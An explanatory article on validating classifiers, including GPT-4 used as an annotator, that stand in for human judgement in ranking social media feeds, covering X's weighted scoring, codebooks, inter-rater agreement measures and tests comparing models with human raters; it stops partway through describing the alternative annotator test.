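# Validating classifiers that stand in for human annotation in content ranking

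## What does a classifier stand in for when it helps rank a feed?

Social media feeds, video recommenders and search engines hold far more items than anyone can look at, so they rank them and show the top ones. Most feeds rank posts largely by predicting how likely a given user is to like, click or reply to each one. Some systems also use proxy classifiers, which are models that estimate something a person would otherwise have to judge, such as whether a post is hostile, whether it was worth a reader's time, or whether a web page is relevant to a query. A proxy classifier's score replaces the human judgement, and validating the classifier means checking that the score serves the purpose the judgement was meant to serve.

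A hostility classifier stands in for human labels, which are judgements that particular people (experts, paid raters, surveyed users) made about particular posts, often under written instructions called a codebook. Those labels in turn stand in for hostility itself, the quality of interest or construct, which nobody can observe the way a platform observes a click. A classifier can therefore match its labels closely and still produce a bad ranking, either because the labels didn't capture the construct or because the ranking uses the score in a way that nobody tested.

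### How a feed gets its order

X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code behind its default "For You" feed, which makes it a detailed public example. Its owner, Elon Musk, promised the code on 10 January 2026, and the engineering team announced the release on 20 January, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026).

The notes that X published with the code describe the steps. When a user opens the feed, the system gathers candidates: recent posts from accounts the user follows, and posts from strangers that a retrieval model finds by comparing them with the user's history of engagement. Filters drop duplicates, old posts and posts from blocked accounts. A neural network then predicts, for each remaining post, how likely this user is to take each of fifteen actions, from liking and replying to muting the author and reporting the post. The system multiplies each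 probability by a weight, adds the products, and sorts the posts by the total:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here pᵢ is the predicted probability of action i and wᵢ is its weight. Actions such as likes and reposts have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones. Twitter's 2023 code already contained a sum of this form. Platforms tend to change the weights often, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*.

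X left the weights out of its January release, as VentureBeat's *X open sources its algorithm* pointed out, and added them in August. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a developer's walkthrough of the August code, counts about sixty predictions by then and lists a weight of 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 0.004 for each predicted second of viewing and −234 for a report. The weights multiply one viewer's predicted probabilities, not counts of likes or reports, so readers of the code were wrong to divide 234 by 0.5 and conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are rare, so their weight has to be large to matter. A one-in-two-thousand chance of a report subtracts about 0.12 from the score, slightly more than a one-in-five chance of a like adds.

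We can rank three invented posts for one user using only the August weights for likes, replies and viewing time. We can then add to the sum a classifier that scores hostility from 0 to 1, with an invented weight of −0.3.

| Post | P(like) | P(reply) | Predicted seconds | Sum without classifier | Hostility score | Sum with classifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Insult aimed at the other party's voters | 0.08 | 0.06 | 15 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.13 |
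| Friend asking for hiking advice | 0.12 | 0.04 | 10 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.285 |
| News report on a closed bridge | 0.10 | 0.01 | 20 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

Without the classifier, the insult scores 0.5 × 0.08 + 5 × 0.06 + 0.004 × 15 = 0.40, with three quarters of that coming from the predicted reply. The classifier term subtracts 0.3 × 0.90 = 0.27, which lowers the score to 0.13 and moves the insult from first place to last.

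Small changes to the example undo this. With a weight of −0.1, the insult stays on top, at 0.31 against 0.295 for the friend. It also stays on top if the weight is −0.3 but the classifier fails to detect the insult's sarcasm and scores it 0.3. A classifier that scored every post 0.1 too high would not change the order, because it would lower all three sums equally. How much a classifier's error affects the ranking, if at all, depends partly on the weight, which no test of the classifier can supply.

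A classifier can also affect the order without having a term of its own. In an update of May 2026, X (2026) added a service with classifiers for spam, post category and rule enforcement, and the same notes describe a filter that removes spam and violent posts after ranking. Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, describes a less direct effect in the code of December 2026, where a spam check that runs on Grok, xAI's language model, labels posts that push people to reply. The ranking then leaves predicted replies out of the sum for those posts, though Mick could not confirm that the rule is live because one switch is missing from the public code. The check could defensibly label the friend's question about hiking, since the friend does want replies, and the question would then lose 0.20 and fall below the insult.

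X's most recent large change again concerns user behaviour. In October 2026, Musk announced a ranking model that better predicts how long a user will view a post, and a retrieval model trained to find posts that people read to the end, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm*. X did not disclose how much these models count against likes and replies. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* noted that the announcement did not establish that every user has the new models. It added that reading time does not measure accuracy or quality, since a heated argument can keep people reading just as a useful explanation can.

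The three posts show how such a change could alter a classifier's effect on the ranking even when the classifier stays the same. If the new model predicts 60 seconds of viewing for the insult instead of 15, the insult's score, including the hostility term, rises from 0.13 to 0.31, and it returns to first place.

### Why a model replaces the rater

A platform can check its predictions of engagement against what users then do. If the model gives a 4% chance of a reply, the log records whether the user replied, and over millions of cases the platform can see whether 4% was about right. The log can be wrong, but a logging bug has a definite fix. In late November 2026, Playtech.ro's *Musk își cere scuze pentru videoclipurile proaste care au invadat rețeaua* reported Musk's admission that X had counted video viewing time twice on iPhones, which he blamed for some of the poor videos in people's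 feeds.

The harder problem is what the behaviour means. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), from the university's institute for human-centred AI, describes a study of 715 X users by Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and colleagues. They compared each user's stated values with the posts in two feeds, the one made up of accounts the user follows and the algorithmic one, and found that X was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with the user's values. Replies may be part of the reason. Likes and reposts generally matched users' values, but people often replied to posts in order to argue with them, according to NDTV's *Social Media Algorithms May Show Users Content That Goes Against Their Beliefs*. A model that predicts replies perfectly would therefore predict some arguments perfectly too. (The researchers used an AI model to decide which values each post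 expressed, so the finding itself depends on a proxy classifier.)

Asking people directly avoids the ambiguity, but nobody can ask about every post. In *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023) collected 10,000 political Facebook posts from a single month and had two researchers label 405 of them. Each post needed a rating for each of eight anti-democratic attitudes, so one pass through the sample took 3,240 ratings. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* estimates that X gathers a few thousand candidate posts to answer one request from one user. For some constructs, such as whether a post was worth reading, the label also depends on the reader, so the platform would need one for every pair of post and reader.

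Developers build proxy classifiers in several ways, which differ in whose judgement the classifier copies and what the human labels are needed for.

The older method is to train a model on human labels. For example, raters label thousands of posts as spam or not spam, and the model learns to predict those labels from the text. Jia and colleagues note that platforms often develop moderation models from crowdsourced labels. Such a model also learns its raters' habits, including ones the codebook never mentioned, because anything that helps predict the label is useful in training.

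With a large language model, a developer can skip the training and put the codebook in the prompt. Jia and colleagues turned their two researchers' coding scheme into instructions for GPT-4, with one prompt for each attitude, and added up the eight ratings. They needed human labels only to refine the prompts and test the result. This approach is inexpensive, and anyone can read the classifier's definition of the construct in the prompt. But the model may not apply the instructions as the researchers would, and reading the prompt is not enough to detect a difference.

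Other classifiers predict users' survey answers. A platform asks some users about a post they have just seen, then trains a model to estimate how everyone else would have answered. Meta has done this, and Facebook has, for example, asked users whether posts were good or bad for the world. Because readers rather than experts supply the labels, this method suits a construct like "worthwhile" much better than one like "false". However, the labels come only from users who answer surveys, who may differ from those who don't.

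### Four links to validate

A chain of four links connects the construct to a change in somebody's behaviour or feelings, and evidence about one link is not evidence about the next.

| Link | Question | Kind of test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Construct to human label | Do the labels capture the quality of interest? | Have several people label the same posts independently; compare the labels with other measures of the construct |
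| Human label to classifier score | Does the model reproduce the labels on new posts? | Measure agreement on a held-out set: labelled posts that nobody used for training or prompt-writing |
| Score to what people see | Does the score change the feed as intended? | Rank the same candidates with and without the score; have people label the posts that reach the top |
| What people see to what they do or feel | Does the changed feed change anyone? | Assign users to feeds at random; compare their behaviour and survey answers |

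The step from construct to label is easy to overlook because labels look like data. Jia and colleagues took a scale from political science that measures people's attitudes, with questions such as how warmly a respondent rates the other party. To apply it to posts, they rated how far a post would promote each attitude in its audience. For partisan animosity, their coders looked for two things, partisan name-calling and emotion or exaggeration. A post with neither got a 1, a post with one of them got a 2, and a post with both got a 3. This rule is sensible and usable, but taken literally it gives a 1 to a post arguing in measured prose that the other party's voters should lose their jobs. Two careful coders would agree on that 1, so agreement between coders cannot detect the problem, but a comparison with how readers feel after seeing the post might.

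Testing the classifier against its labels is more routine, provided the developers hold some labels back. Jia and colleagues refined their prompts on 205 of the 405 posts and kept 200 for the final comparison. If they had used all 405 for both, a good result might have shown only that the prompts fit those particular posts.

A ranking system can still adjust and filter posts after scoring them. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports that in X's August code, the second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, posts from strangers keep 75%, and a further step spreads out similar posts. The system then selects 50 posts and shows 35. Social Media Today reported in January 2026 that the average user sees only 20 to 30 posts a day in the feed. Nearly all of a classifier's effect is therefore on the few posts near the cutoff, which may be quite unlike the random sample used to test it.

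The weights also change. Mick found that the weight on a predicted "not interested" response went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in December, and that the weight on a like had reached 0.708 by December. A classifier term with a fixed weight would have counted for less relative to both in December than in August, even if the classifier itself stayed the same. A platform that wants to know how its classifier affects the feed therefore has to repeat this test whenever the rest of the sum changes.

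Measuring how the feed affects people calls for an experiment with random assignment. Comparing people who see many hostile posts with people who see few would not isolate the feed's effect, because the two groups probably differed to begin with and their past behaviour influenced which posts they were shown.

This last test is not enough on its own, even though effects on people are what anyone cares about, because an experiment on the finished system tests the whole chain at once. If it finds no effect, the classifier may have been poor, the ranking may have barely changed, or hostile posts may have little effect on the people in the study. A positive result is also ambiguous. If a hostility classifier in practice pushes down politics of every kind, people might become calmer because they see less politics. Jia and colleagues partly addressed this problem by running their feed experiment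 first with human labels, as a stand-in for a perfect classifier, and then with GPT-4's ratings.

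## Which human labels is a classifier checked against, and how far can they be trusted?

In the first feed experiment by Jia and colleagues, human labels stood in for a perfect classifier. Labels can do this only if the people who made them judged the construct well. Most labels come from expert coders, paid crowd raters or surveyed users, and which group is best depends on the construct.

Expert annotators suit constructs that take study to recognise. Jia and colleagues used two members of their own team, who had also written the codebook. Experts are scarce, so expert-labelled datasets tend to be small. Any assumption that two coders share, political or otherwise, also affects every label.

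Crowd raters are easier to find and can give several opinions on each post. For *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) hired 34 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to label 1,000 posts about the 2024 US election for five qualities, including hate speech and satire. Each worker labelled about 88 posts, or three labels per post, at a rate equivalent to $15 an hour. Assuming one minute per label, wages would be about $750 for the 1,000 posts and about $73,000 for all 97,696 posts in the collection. Crowd raters do best with qualities that an ordinary reader can spot after short instructions. They are also an unrepresentative sample of readers. Of these 34, 24 were men and only two were under 35.

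Only users can say whether a post was worth their time, so a platform has to survey them. Surveys are cheap, but each question interrupts someone, so the platform can't ask often. The main bias comes from nonresponse. Suppose that half of a post's readers found it worthwhile, and that 10% of those readers answer the survey, against 5% of the rest. Two thirds of the answers will then be favourable. Collecting ten times as many answers would make this estimate more precise but no less biased. The platform can give more weight to answers from the kinds of user who rarely respond, but this fails if people stay silent because of what they thought of the post.

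### From a survey of people to a codebook for posts

Good raters still need to know what to look for. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, argue that developers often confuse a construct with its operationalisation, the procedure that turns it into a number. One of their examples is software that US health systems use to pick patients for extra care. Its developers wanted to find the patients with the greatest needs, but they predicted which patients would have the greatest costs. Black and white patients with similar needs had generated very different costs because they had unequal access to care. Only 18% of the patients that one such model picked were black. Comparing predicted costs with actual costs would not have exposed this.

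Construct validity is how well a measurement captures what it is supposed to. In Jacobs and Wallach's account, it is a matter of degree, and researchers support it with several kinds of evidence. It differs from reliability, which is whether repeating a procedure gives the same result.

Jia and colleagues had the advantage of adapting a questionnaire that Jan Voelkel and colleagues had already used to compare ways of strengthening democratic attitudes in a study of 32,059 people. Each post's eight ratings add up to a total between 8 and 24. In the table, alpha measures how well the two coders agreed, with 1 meaning perfect agreement.

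| Attitude | What it means in a person | What coders look for in a post, besides emotion or exaggeration | Alpha |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Partisan animosity | Dislike of opposing partisans | Partisan name-calling | 0.889 |
| Support for undemocratic practices | Willingness to give up democratic principles for partisan gain | Support for such practices; partisan name-calling | 0.798 |
| Support for partisan violence | Willingness to use violent tactics against opposing partisans | Support for such violence; partisan name-calling | 0.697 |
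| Support for undemocratic candidates | Willingness to overlook undemocratic practices to elect one's own side | Support for such candidates; partisan name-calling | 0.798 |
| Opposition to bipartisanship | Resistance to working across parties | Name-calling or terms that reduce trust | 0.810 |
| Social distrust | Distrust of people in general | Name-calling or terms that reduce trust | 0.775 |
| Social distance | Resistance to personal contact with opposing partisans | Terms that increase distrust, hate or prejudice; events that damage communities | 0.807 |
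| Biased evaluation of politicised facts | Doubt about facts that favour the other side | Partial facts, or a political stance on a controversial issue | 0.756 |

"Emotion or exaggeration" counts towards all eight ratings. The researchers added it while drafting the codebook; it was not part of the original construct. Applying the printed rules literally to three invented posts shows how much it matters.

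A feed that downranked posts by their total ratings would place a calm proposal to close polling stations in the other party's strongholds above a post mourning the victims of a mass shooting. The mourning post has no political target, but its emotion alone earns a 2 on six of the attitudes, for a total of at least 14. The proposal is one of the questionnaire's own examples of an undemocratic practice. For that attitude, the rule gives a 2 for name-calling or emotion without support for the practice, and a 3 for name-calling, emotion and support together, but it has no rating for support alone. Even if a coder chose a 3, the proposal's total would be about 11. By comparison, a post that calls the other party's voters traitors in capital letters, but proposes nothing, totals at least 17. It gets a 3 each for animosity, opposition to bipartisanship and social distrust, and at least a 2 each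 for undemocratic practices, violence and biased evaluation.

In Jacobs and Wallach's terms, the proposal reveals a weakness in content validity, because the codebook misses part of the construct. The mourning post reveals a weakness in discriminant validity, because the score also picks up emotional tone.

The coders seem to have applied a more sensible standard than their written rules. They gave a 1 for undemocratic practices to 99% of the 200 posts held back for testing, although only 79% of their ratings across all eight attitudes were 1s. If they had given a 2 to every post with name-calling or emotion, they would have given far more 2s. GPT-4 received the printed rule, which may be why it agreed with the coders so poorly on this attitude. The labels may well be better than the codebook, but if so, the codebook doesn't fully describe what the labels measure.

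The questionnaire was designed to measure people's attitudes, but its definitions can also be applied to texts. They gave Jia and colleagues a more careful starting point than a developer's own idea of "toxic" would have. The evidence that the questionnaire works does not carry over, because it concerns people answering questions about themselves, whereas the coders were estimating a post's effect on other people. An angry insult may well stir up more animosity than a calm proposal to close polling stations. If so, the emphasis on tone is partly right, but this is a claim about readers' reactions, and the same insult could affect a Democrat and a Republican differently.

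Measuring readers' attitudes after they see single posts would test that claim. Jacobs and Wallach use the term predictive validity when a measurement predicts something relevant that was not used to produce it. The feed experiments provide some evidence of this for the total score, but not for each of the eight ratings. Jia and colleagues did not claim that their codebook was perfect and expected others to refine it.

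### How much two raters agree

Raw agreement, the share of posts on which two raters give the same label, is misleading when the quality is rare. Suppose two raters label 100 posts as follows:

| | Rater B: hostile | Rater B: not hostile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Rater A: hostile** | 5 | 5 |
| **Rater A: not hostile** | 5 | 85 |

They agree on 90 posts. But each of them calls only 10% of posts hostile, so they would often agree even if they labelled at random at those rates. Both would say "hostile" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of posts and "not hostile" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, which makes chance agreement 82%. Cohen's kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the raters achieved:

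kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. If the raters had agreed on 45 hostile posts and 45 others, with the same ten disagreements, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.80. The lower kappa in the earlier example is a useful warning for anyone who wants to downrank hostile posts, because when one rater there called a post hostile, the other agreed only half the time.

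Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

For the 100 posts, alpha is 0.45, almost the same as kappa. Alpha is more flexible because it works with any number of raters and with missing labels. On an ordered scale, it can also treat a 1 against a 3 as a worse disagreement than a 1 against a 2.

The coders' alpha for the total democratic attitude score was 0.895, higher than for any of the eight individual attitudes. One reason is that when a coder is slightly harsh on one attitude and slightly lenient on another, the errors partly cancel in the sum. The shared emotion factor probably also raises the alpha, because two coders who agree that a post is emotional already agree on part of every rating.

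The two coders had written the rules together, so other people using the same codebook might agree less. In the test set, 99% of posts got a 1 for undemocratic practices. If the same is true of all 405 posts, only about four got a different rating, and the alpha of 0.798 for that attitude depends on those few posts.

The crowd workers hired by Wang and colleagues reached an average alpha of 0.62, counting only the best set of labels for each category. Their posts and categories were different, so this is not a clean comparison between experts and crowds. Wang and colleagues justified labelling only 1% of their posts with simulations in which that share was enough as long as reliability exceeded 0.7. Their raters fell short of that, which weakens the case for their sample size.

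### When raters disagree and nobody is wrong

Low agreement can result from careless raters or from posts that have more than one reasonable label. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes ambiguity, where a rater lacks the context to tell what the poster meant, from vagueness, where the concept itself is poorly defined. Showing raters the rest of a thread may settle whether "great job, senator" is sarcastic, but whether sarcasm counts as hostile depends on how hostility is defined.

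*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines how such cases distort the testing of models that replace human raters. Raters usually have to pick one answer, even if they find several reasonable. Suppose ten people rate the senator post. Four think only "not hostile" is reasonable, while six would accept either answer but pick "not hostile" when forced to choose. All ten labels are the same, as they would be for a recipe. Guerdan and colleagues prove that even if raters make no mistakes, their forced choices can't reveal which answers they find reasonable unless the options cover every case, for example by including a "maybe" for people who find both answers reasonable.

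A model might also find both answers reasonable but pick "hostile" when forced to choose. It would then appear to contradict all ten raters, even though it reads the post as six of them do. A model that misread the post and answered "not hostile" would agree with all ten. The later version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, tested nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks. Choosing a model by its agreement with forced choices sometimes led to one that performed worse, by 31% in the worst case, than the model that would have been chosen by asking for every reasonable answer.

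Collecting more labels per post also helps. For 30% of items in simulations for the earlier version, using a single rating instead of the whole population's ratings changed the decision about whether to allow the item. The simulated population was designed to disagree a great deal, so the share could be much lower for clear-cut constructs.

Raters disagree partly because of who they are. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), raters from outside the targeted group gave lower toxicity ratings than raters inside it to content about Asian people, but higher ratings to content about black people, LGBTQ+ people and women. Developers therefore can't assume that outsiders always miss harm. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) reports that polarised labels for toxicity and hate speech were linked to raters' ethnicity in all but one of its datasets, and that gender was another consistent factor. Wang and colleagues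 also describe political ideology and affiliation as influences on their raters' labels, though 34 people are too few to show how strong that influence is among raters in general.

Averaging ratings can hide disagreement between raters. In *Alexandria*, Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025) tested the classifiers behind a tool for reordering feeds on X. They had five people rate whether a post expressed a value not at all (0), weakly (1) or strongly (2), then rounded the mean to the nearest whole number. If three people say 0 and two say 2, the mean is 0.8 and the label becomes "weakly present", which none of the five chose. A majority vote would give 0 and discard the two ratings of 2. If those two raters are the only ones who belong to the group that a post insults, a classifier can match the label and still miss what they saw. Keeping the individual ratings lets a developer check agreement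 with each group separately. The developer must then decide whose judgement should count, which agreement statistics can't settle.

### Who should choose the construct?

The same difficulty arises in deciding what to measure. Jacobs and Wallach describe some constructs as essentially contested, meaning that people understand them in conflicting ways. Their main example is fairness, and "good for democracy" seems to qualify too. Disputes over how to measure such a construct are often disputes about values, and Jacobs and Wallach want people to argue about those values openly instead of hiding the disagreement in the mathematics.

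Jia and colleagues defend starting from established social science. Researchers have already defined and tested its constructs, and a published definition gives critics something specific to attack. One reason not to leave the choice entirely to each reader is that partisan animosity affects other people, and someone who enjoys insults aimed at the other party has little reason to ask for fewer of them. But Jia and colleagues concede that their method doesn't determine which values to encode or who decides. They also note that anger can be an appropriate response to injustice, and a feed that reliably buried anger would bury some legitimate protest.

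Kolluri and colleagues favour letting users choose, because no single set of values suits everyone on a platform. Their tool lets users raise or lower 78 values in their own feeds. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of problems with central decisions. Some users want to avoid misinformation, while others want to see what their relatives are reading so they can discuss it with them. People who repeat racist abuse to expose it report that platforms mistake their posts for hate speech.

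Users still choose from a list of values that somebody else wrote. Kolluri and colleagues began with 145 values from six published lists, removed those that a classifier couldn't judge from a single post, and merged those that tended to occur together. One value they removed was diversity of content, which is a property of a whole feed and which a user might well want. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues object that the remaining list doesn't represent how values conflict. They use Shalom Schwartz's psychological theory of 19 values, which places opposing values, such as achievement and caring, across from each other. They leave open how platforms, communities and users should divide control.

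Letting users choose seems most defensible when the choice mainly affects them, as with a preference for more humour. Good labels are still needed, because a user who asks for more "caring" content relies on somebody's definition of caring. Offering more values also means checking more of them. Kolluri and colleagues checked 12 values against human ratings, with 30 posts per value and five raters per post, or 1,800 judgements. The same check for all 78 values would take 11,700.

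## How is agreement between a classifier and human annotators measured?

Once developers have labels they trust, they can test whether a classifier reproduces them. The annotators and the classifier use the same codebook. The developers revise the prompt or tune the model on one part of the labelled posts, the development set, then compare the model's scores with the labels on a separate part, the held-out set. If they dislike the result and revise the prompt again, the held-out set becomes a second development set, and they need fresh labels for the next test.

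The prompts can share a codebook and still differ in design. Jia and colleagues used a separate prompt for each attitude and asked GPT-4 for a rating followed by a reason. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues put all 19 of Schwartz's values into one prompt for GPT-4o, because the theory treats the values as related, and included as examples two posts they had scored themselves. Both teams left some randomness in the model's output, so a second run could rate the same post differently. Running the model on the held-out set several times would show how much of its disagreement with people comes from this randomness.

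### Which measure suits which use?

Suppose that people label 1,000 held-out posts and call 50 of them hostile. A classifier flags 60 posts, of which people called 35 hostile.

| | People: hostile | People: not hostile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Classifier: hostile** | 35 | 25 |
| **Classifier: not hostile** | 15 | 925 |

Accuracy is the share of posts on which the classifier and the label match, here 960 out of 1,000, or 0.96. That is hardly better than the 0.95 of a "classifier" that calls every post harmless. Precision is the share of flagged posts that people also called hostile, 35 out of 60, or 0.58. Recall is the share of hostile posts that the classifier flagged, 35 out of 50, or 0.70. F1 combines the two and is low if either is low:

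F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.64

A classifier that never flags anything has a recall of 0, so its F1 is also 0, even though its accuracy can be high. On a scale with more than two ratings, developers can calculate F1 for each rating and average the results.

These measures all treat the classifier's output as a category. Many rankings use a score instead, and for scores the size and pattern of the errors matter. The next table shows how three invented classifiers score five posts. The human score is the share of raters who called the post hostile.

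| Post | Human score | Classifier that scores 0.1 too high | Classifier that halves every score | Classifier that swaps the top two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recipe | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Match report | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Sarcastic joke | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Angry complaint | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| Insult | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.70 |
| **Mean absolute error** | | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
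| **Rank correlation** | | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |

Mean absolute error is the average distance between the classifier's score and the human one. Spearman's rank correlation, usually written ρ, compares only the order. It ranks the posts by each set of scores and takes the difference d between each post's two ranks. If there are n posts and no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

An identical order gives 1, a reversed order gives −1, and unrelated orders give about 0.

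The best of the three classifiers depends on how the platform uses the scores. If the platform sorts posts by hostility alone, it needs a high rank correlation, and the classifier with the smallest average error is the worst choice. If the platform removes every post that scores at least 0.5, rank correlation is not much help, and the developers need precision and recall at that threshold. The classifier that scores too high removes the joke, the one that halves scores removes nothing, and the one that swaps the top two removes exactly the posts that the human scores would remove.

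When a feed ranks posts by a weighted sum, as X's does, the order depends on the differences between posts' scores. Adding 0.1 to every post's classifier score, as in the earlier example of three posts, is harmless. But if the classifier scores only political posts and the rest count as 0, the extra 0.1 lowers every political post relative to the rest when the classifier's weight is negative. Halving every classifier score halves the effect of the weight, which the developers can fix by doubling the weight if they notice. Changing the weight can't fix the swapped pair. With a weight of −0.3, the complaint's ranking score drops by 0.045 too much and the insult's by 0.03 too little.

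A weighted sum also requires calibration, which means that scores match observed frequencies. When a calibrated classifier scores posts at 0.8, people label 80% of them hostile. Developers set the weight by deciding how much engagement to give up for a given reduction in hostility, and they can't decide that sensibly if 0.8 means 80% for one kind of post and 30% for another. But calibration isn't sufficient either. A classifier that gave every post the base rate, 0.05 in the example with 1,000 posts, would be calibrated but would never change the order of the posts.

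### GPT-4 and the eight attitudes

In 2023, Jia and colleagues used several of these measures to compare an early version of GPT-4 with their two coders. On the 200 test posts, the rank correlation between the model's total scores and the coders' was 0.75, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.78. The model agreed with the coders somewhat less than they agreed with each other (0.895). GPT-3.5, the previous model, did about as well.

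The mean absolute error of GPT-4's total was 1.2 points on a scale from 8 to 24. Most posts were near the bottom of that scale. Since 79% of the coders' individual ratings were 1s, the average post's total must have been between about 1.7 and 3.3 points above the minimum, so a model that gave every post an 8 would have had an average error of that size. GPT-4 was clearly better than this, but by less than an error of 1.2 on a 16-point range suggests.

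Agreement on the separate attitudes varied far more:

| Attitude | Alpha | Accuracy | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Partisan animosity | 0.806 | 0.905 | 0.711 |
| Support for undemocratic practices | −0.093 | 0.725 | 0.303 |
| Support for partisan violence | 0.730 | 0.900 | 0.865 |
| Support for undemocratic candidates | 0.321 | 0.975 | 0.496 |
| Opposition to bipartisanship | 0.689 | 0.890 | 0.561 |
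| Social distrust | 0.608 | 0.790 | 0.611 |
| Social distance | 0.685 | 0.775 | 0.551 |
| Biased evaluation of politicised facts | 0.507 | 0.560 | 0.515 |

The highest accuracy in the table, 0.975 for undemocratic candidates, is also the most misleading. The coders gave about 99% of posts a 1 for this attitude, so a model that always answered 1 would have scored 0.99. The imbalance also inflates GPT-4's mean accuracy over the eight attitudes, which was 0.815, compared with 0.792 for always answering 1. Jia and colleagues reported F1 because of this imbalance.

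For undemocratic practices, the negative alpha means GPT-4 and the coders agreed slightly less than chance would predict. The accuracy of 0.725 means they differed on 55 of the 200 posts. The coders rated only about two posts above 1, so GPT-4 must have given a 2 or a 3 to at least 53 posts that the coders rated 1. One would expect this if GPT-4 followed the printed rule more literally than the coders did.

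Jia and colleagues replied that the two rare attitudes hardly mattered for the ranking. Nearly every post was rated 1 on both, so they contributed little to the differences between posts' totals, and errors on them did not seem to harm the overall agreement. This is a sound defense of the total, which is all the feed used, because the correlation of 0.75 already includes those errors. But the claim that the rare attitudes contributed little fits the coders' totals better than GPT-4's. GPT-4's 53 or more mistaken ratings of undemocratic practices each added at least one point to a post's total, or more than a quarter of a point per post on average. These errors mostly added noise to its totals.

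The reply also doesn't apply when someone wants to use one of the rare ratings by itself, for example to warn readers about posts that support ignoring court rulings. The test set contains about two such posts, too few to show how well GPT-4 detects them. GPT-4 also did poorly on biased evaluation of facts, which was not especially rare, giving the wrong rating on 88 of 200 posts.

### Beating one annotator and matching a panel

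An alpha of 0.78 or an average error of 1.2 is hard to judge without knowing how well a person would do. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues compared GPT-4o with individual people on 4,562 posts from X, each rated by at least four people for each of the 19 values on a scale from 0 to 6 (an appendix says 4,503 posts). They measured the model's error on a post as the distance between its rating and the average human rating, and a person's error as the distance between that person's rating and the average of the other people's ratings.

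The model's mean absolute error was 0.95, against 1.07 for a person. Its error was higher than a person's on three values: stimulation (1.05 against 0.93), achievement (0.98 against 0.93) and personal security (0.63 against 0.46). The paper's text lists hedonism instead of personal security, but its table shows a lower error for the model than for a person on hedonism. The researchers also calculated the root mean squared error, which gives more weight to large errors because it squares them before averaging. This was 1.45 for the model and 1.74 for a person.

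The comparison slightly favours the model. If four people rated a post, the model is compared with the average of all four ratings, while each person is compared with the average of the other three, which is noisier. If the model's and each person's errors were random, independent and equally large, the model's measured error would still be about 3% lower than a person's. The actual gap in mean absolute error is about 11%, so this difference in averages explains only part of it.

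Using an average as the target also gives the model an advantage over individual raters. If two people rate a post 0 and two rate it 6, the average is 3. Each person is 4 points from the average of the other three, while a model that predicts 3 has no error, even though nobody chose that rating. A model that gives middle ratings to divisive posts can therefore have a lower error than every individual rater without reflecting any rater's view. For a value that few posts express, a model that always predicted 0 might also have a small error, so the low errors for dominance (0.60) and resources (0.53) are weak evidence of agreement unless that model's error is known.

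The larger limitation is that a single annotator is a low standard. One person's rating is unreliable, which is why people average several, and the average of four is much better. The published errors allow a rough estimate of where GPT-4o falls between one rater and four. If raters' errors are random and independent, and four people rated each post, a rater's root mean squared error of 1.74 against the average of the other three implies that a single rating is typically about 1.5 points from the average that a very large panel would give. The same reasoning gives about 1.2 points for the model and about 0.75 for an average of four raters. GPT-4o would then be about as accurate as one and a half annotators. That is good for the price, but a developer who replaced a panel of four with the model would get worse labels.

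### The alternative annotator test

A model that does better on average than one human annotator may do so by chance. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a statistical test for deciding whether a model is a reasonable substitute for hiring another annotator. It works best with at least three people who have labelled the same randomly chosen items, such as three crowd workers labelling the same 100 posts.

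1. Leave out one worker, and treat the labels of the other two as the target.
2. For each post, calculate how well the model's label matches the target and how well the absent worker's label does. For categories, the match is the share of the remaining workers who chose the same label. For numerical ratings, it is based on the distance from theirs.
3. Count how often each does at least as well as the other. Say that the model matches better on 12 posts, the worker matches better on 14, and they tie on 74. The model does at least as well on 86% of posts and the worker on 88%.
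4. Test whether the model's percentage is higher than the worker's minus a margin, ε. The margin allows for the model being cheaper. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators such as trained students, and 0.2 for experts.
5. Repeat with each of the other workers left out, and correct for having run several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the workers.

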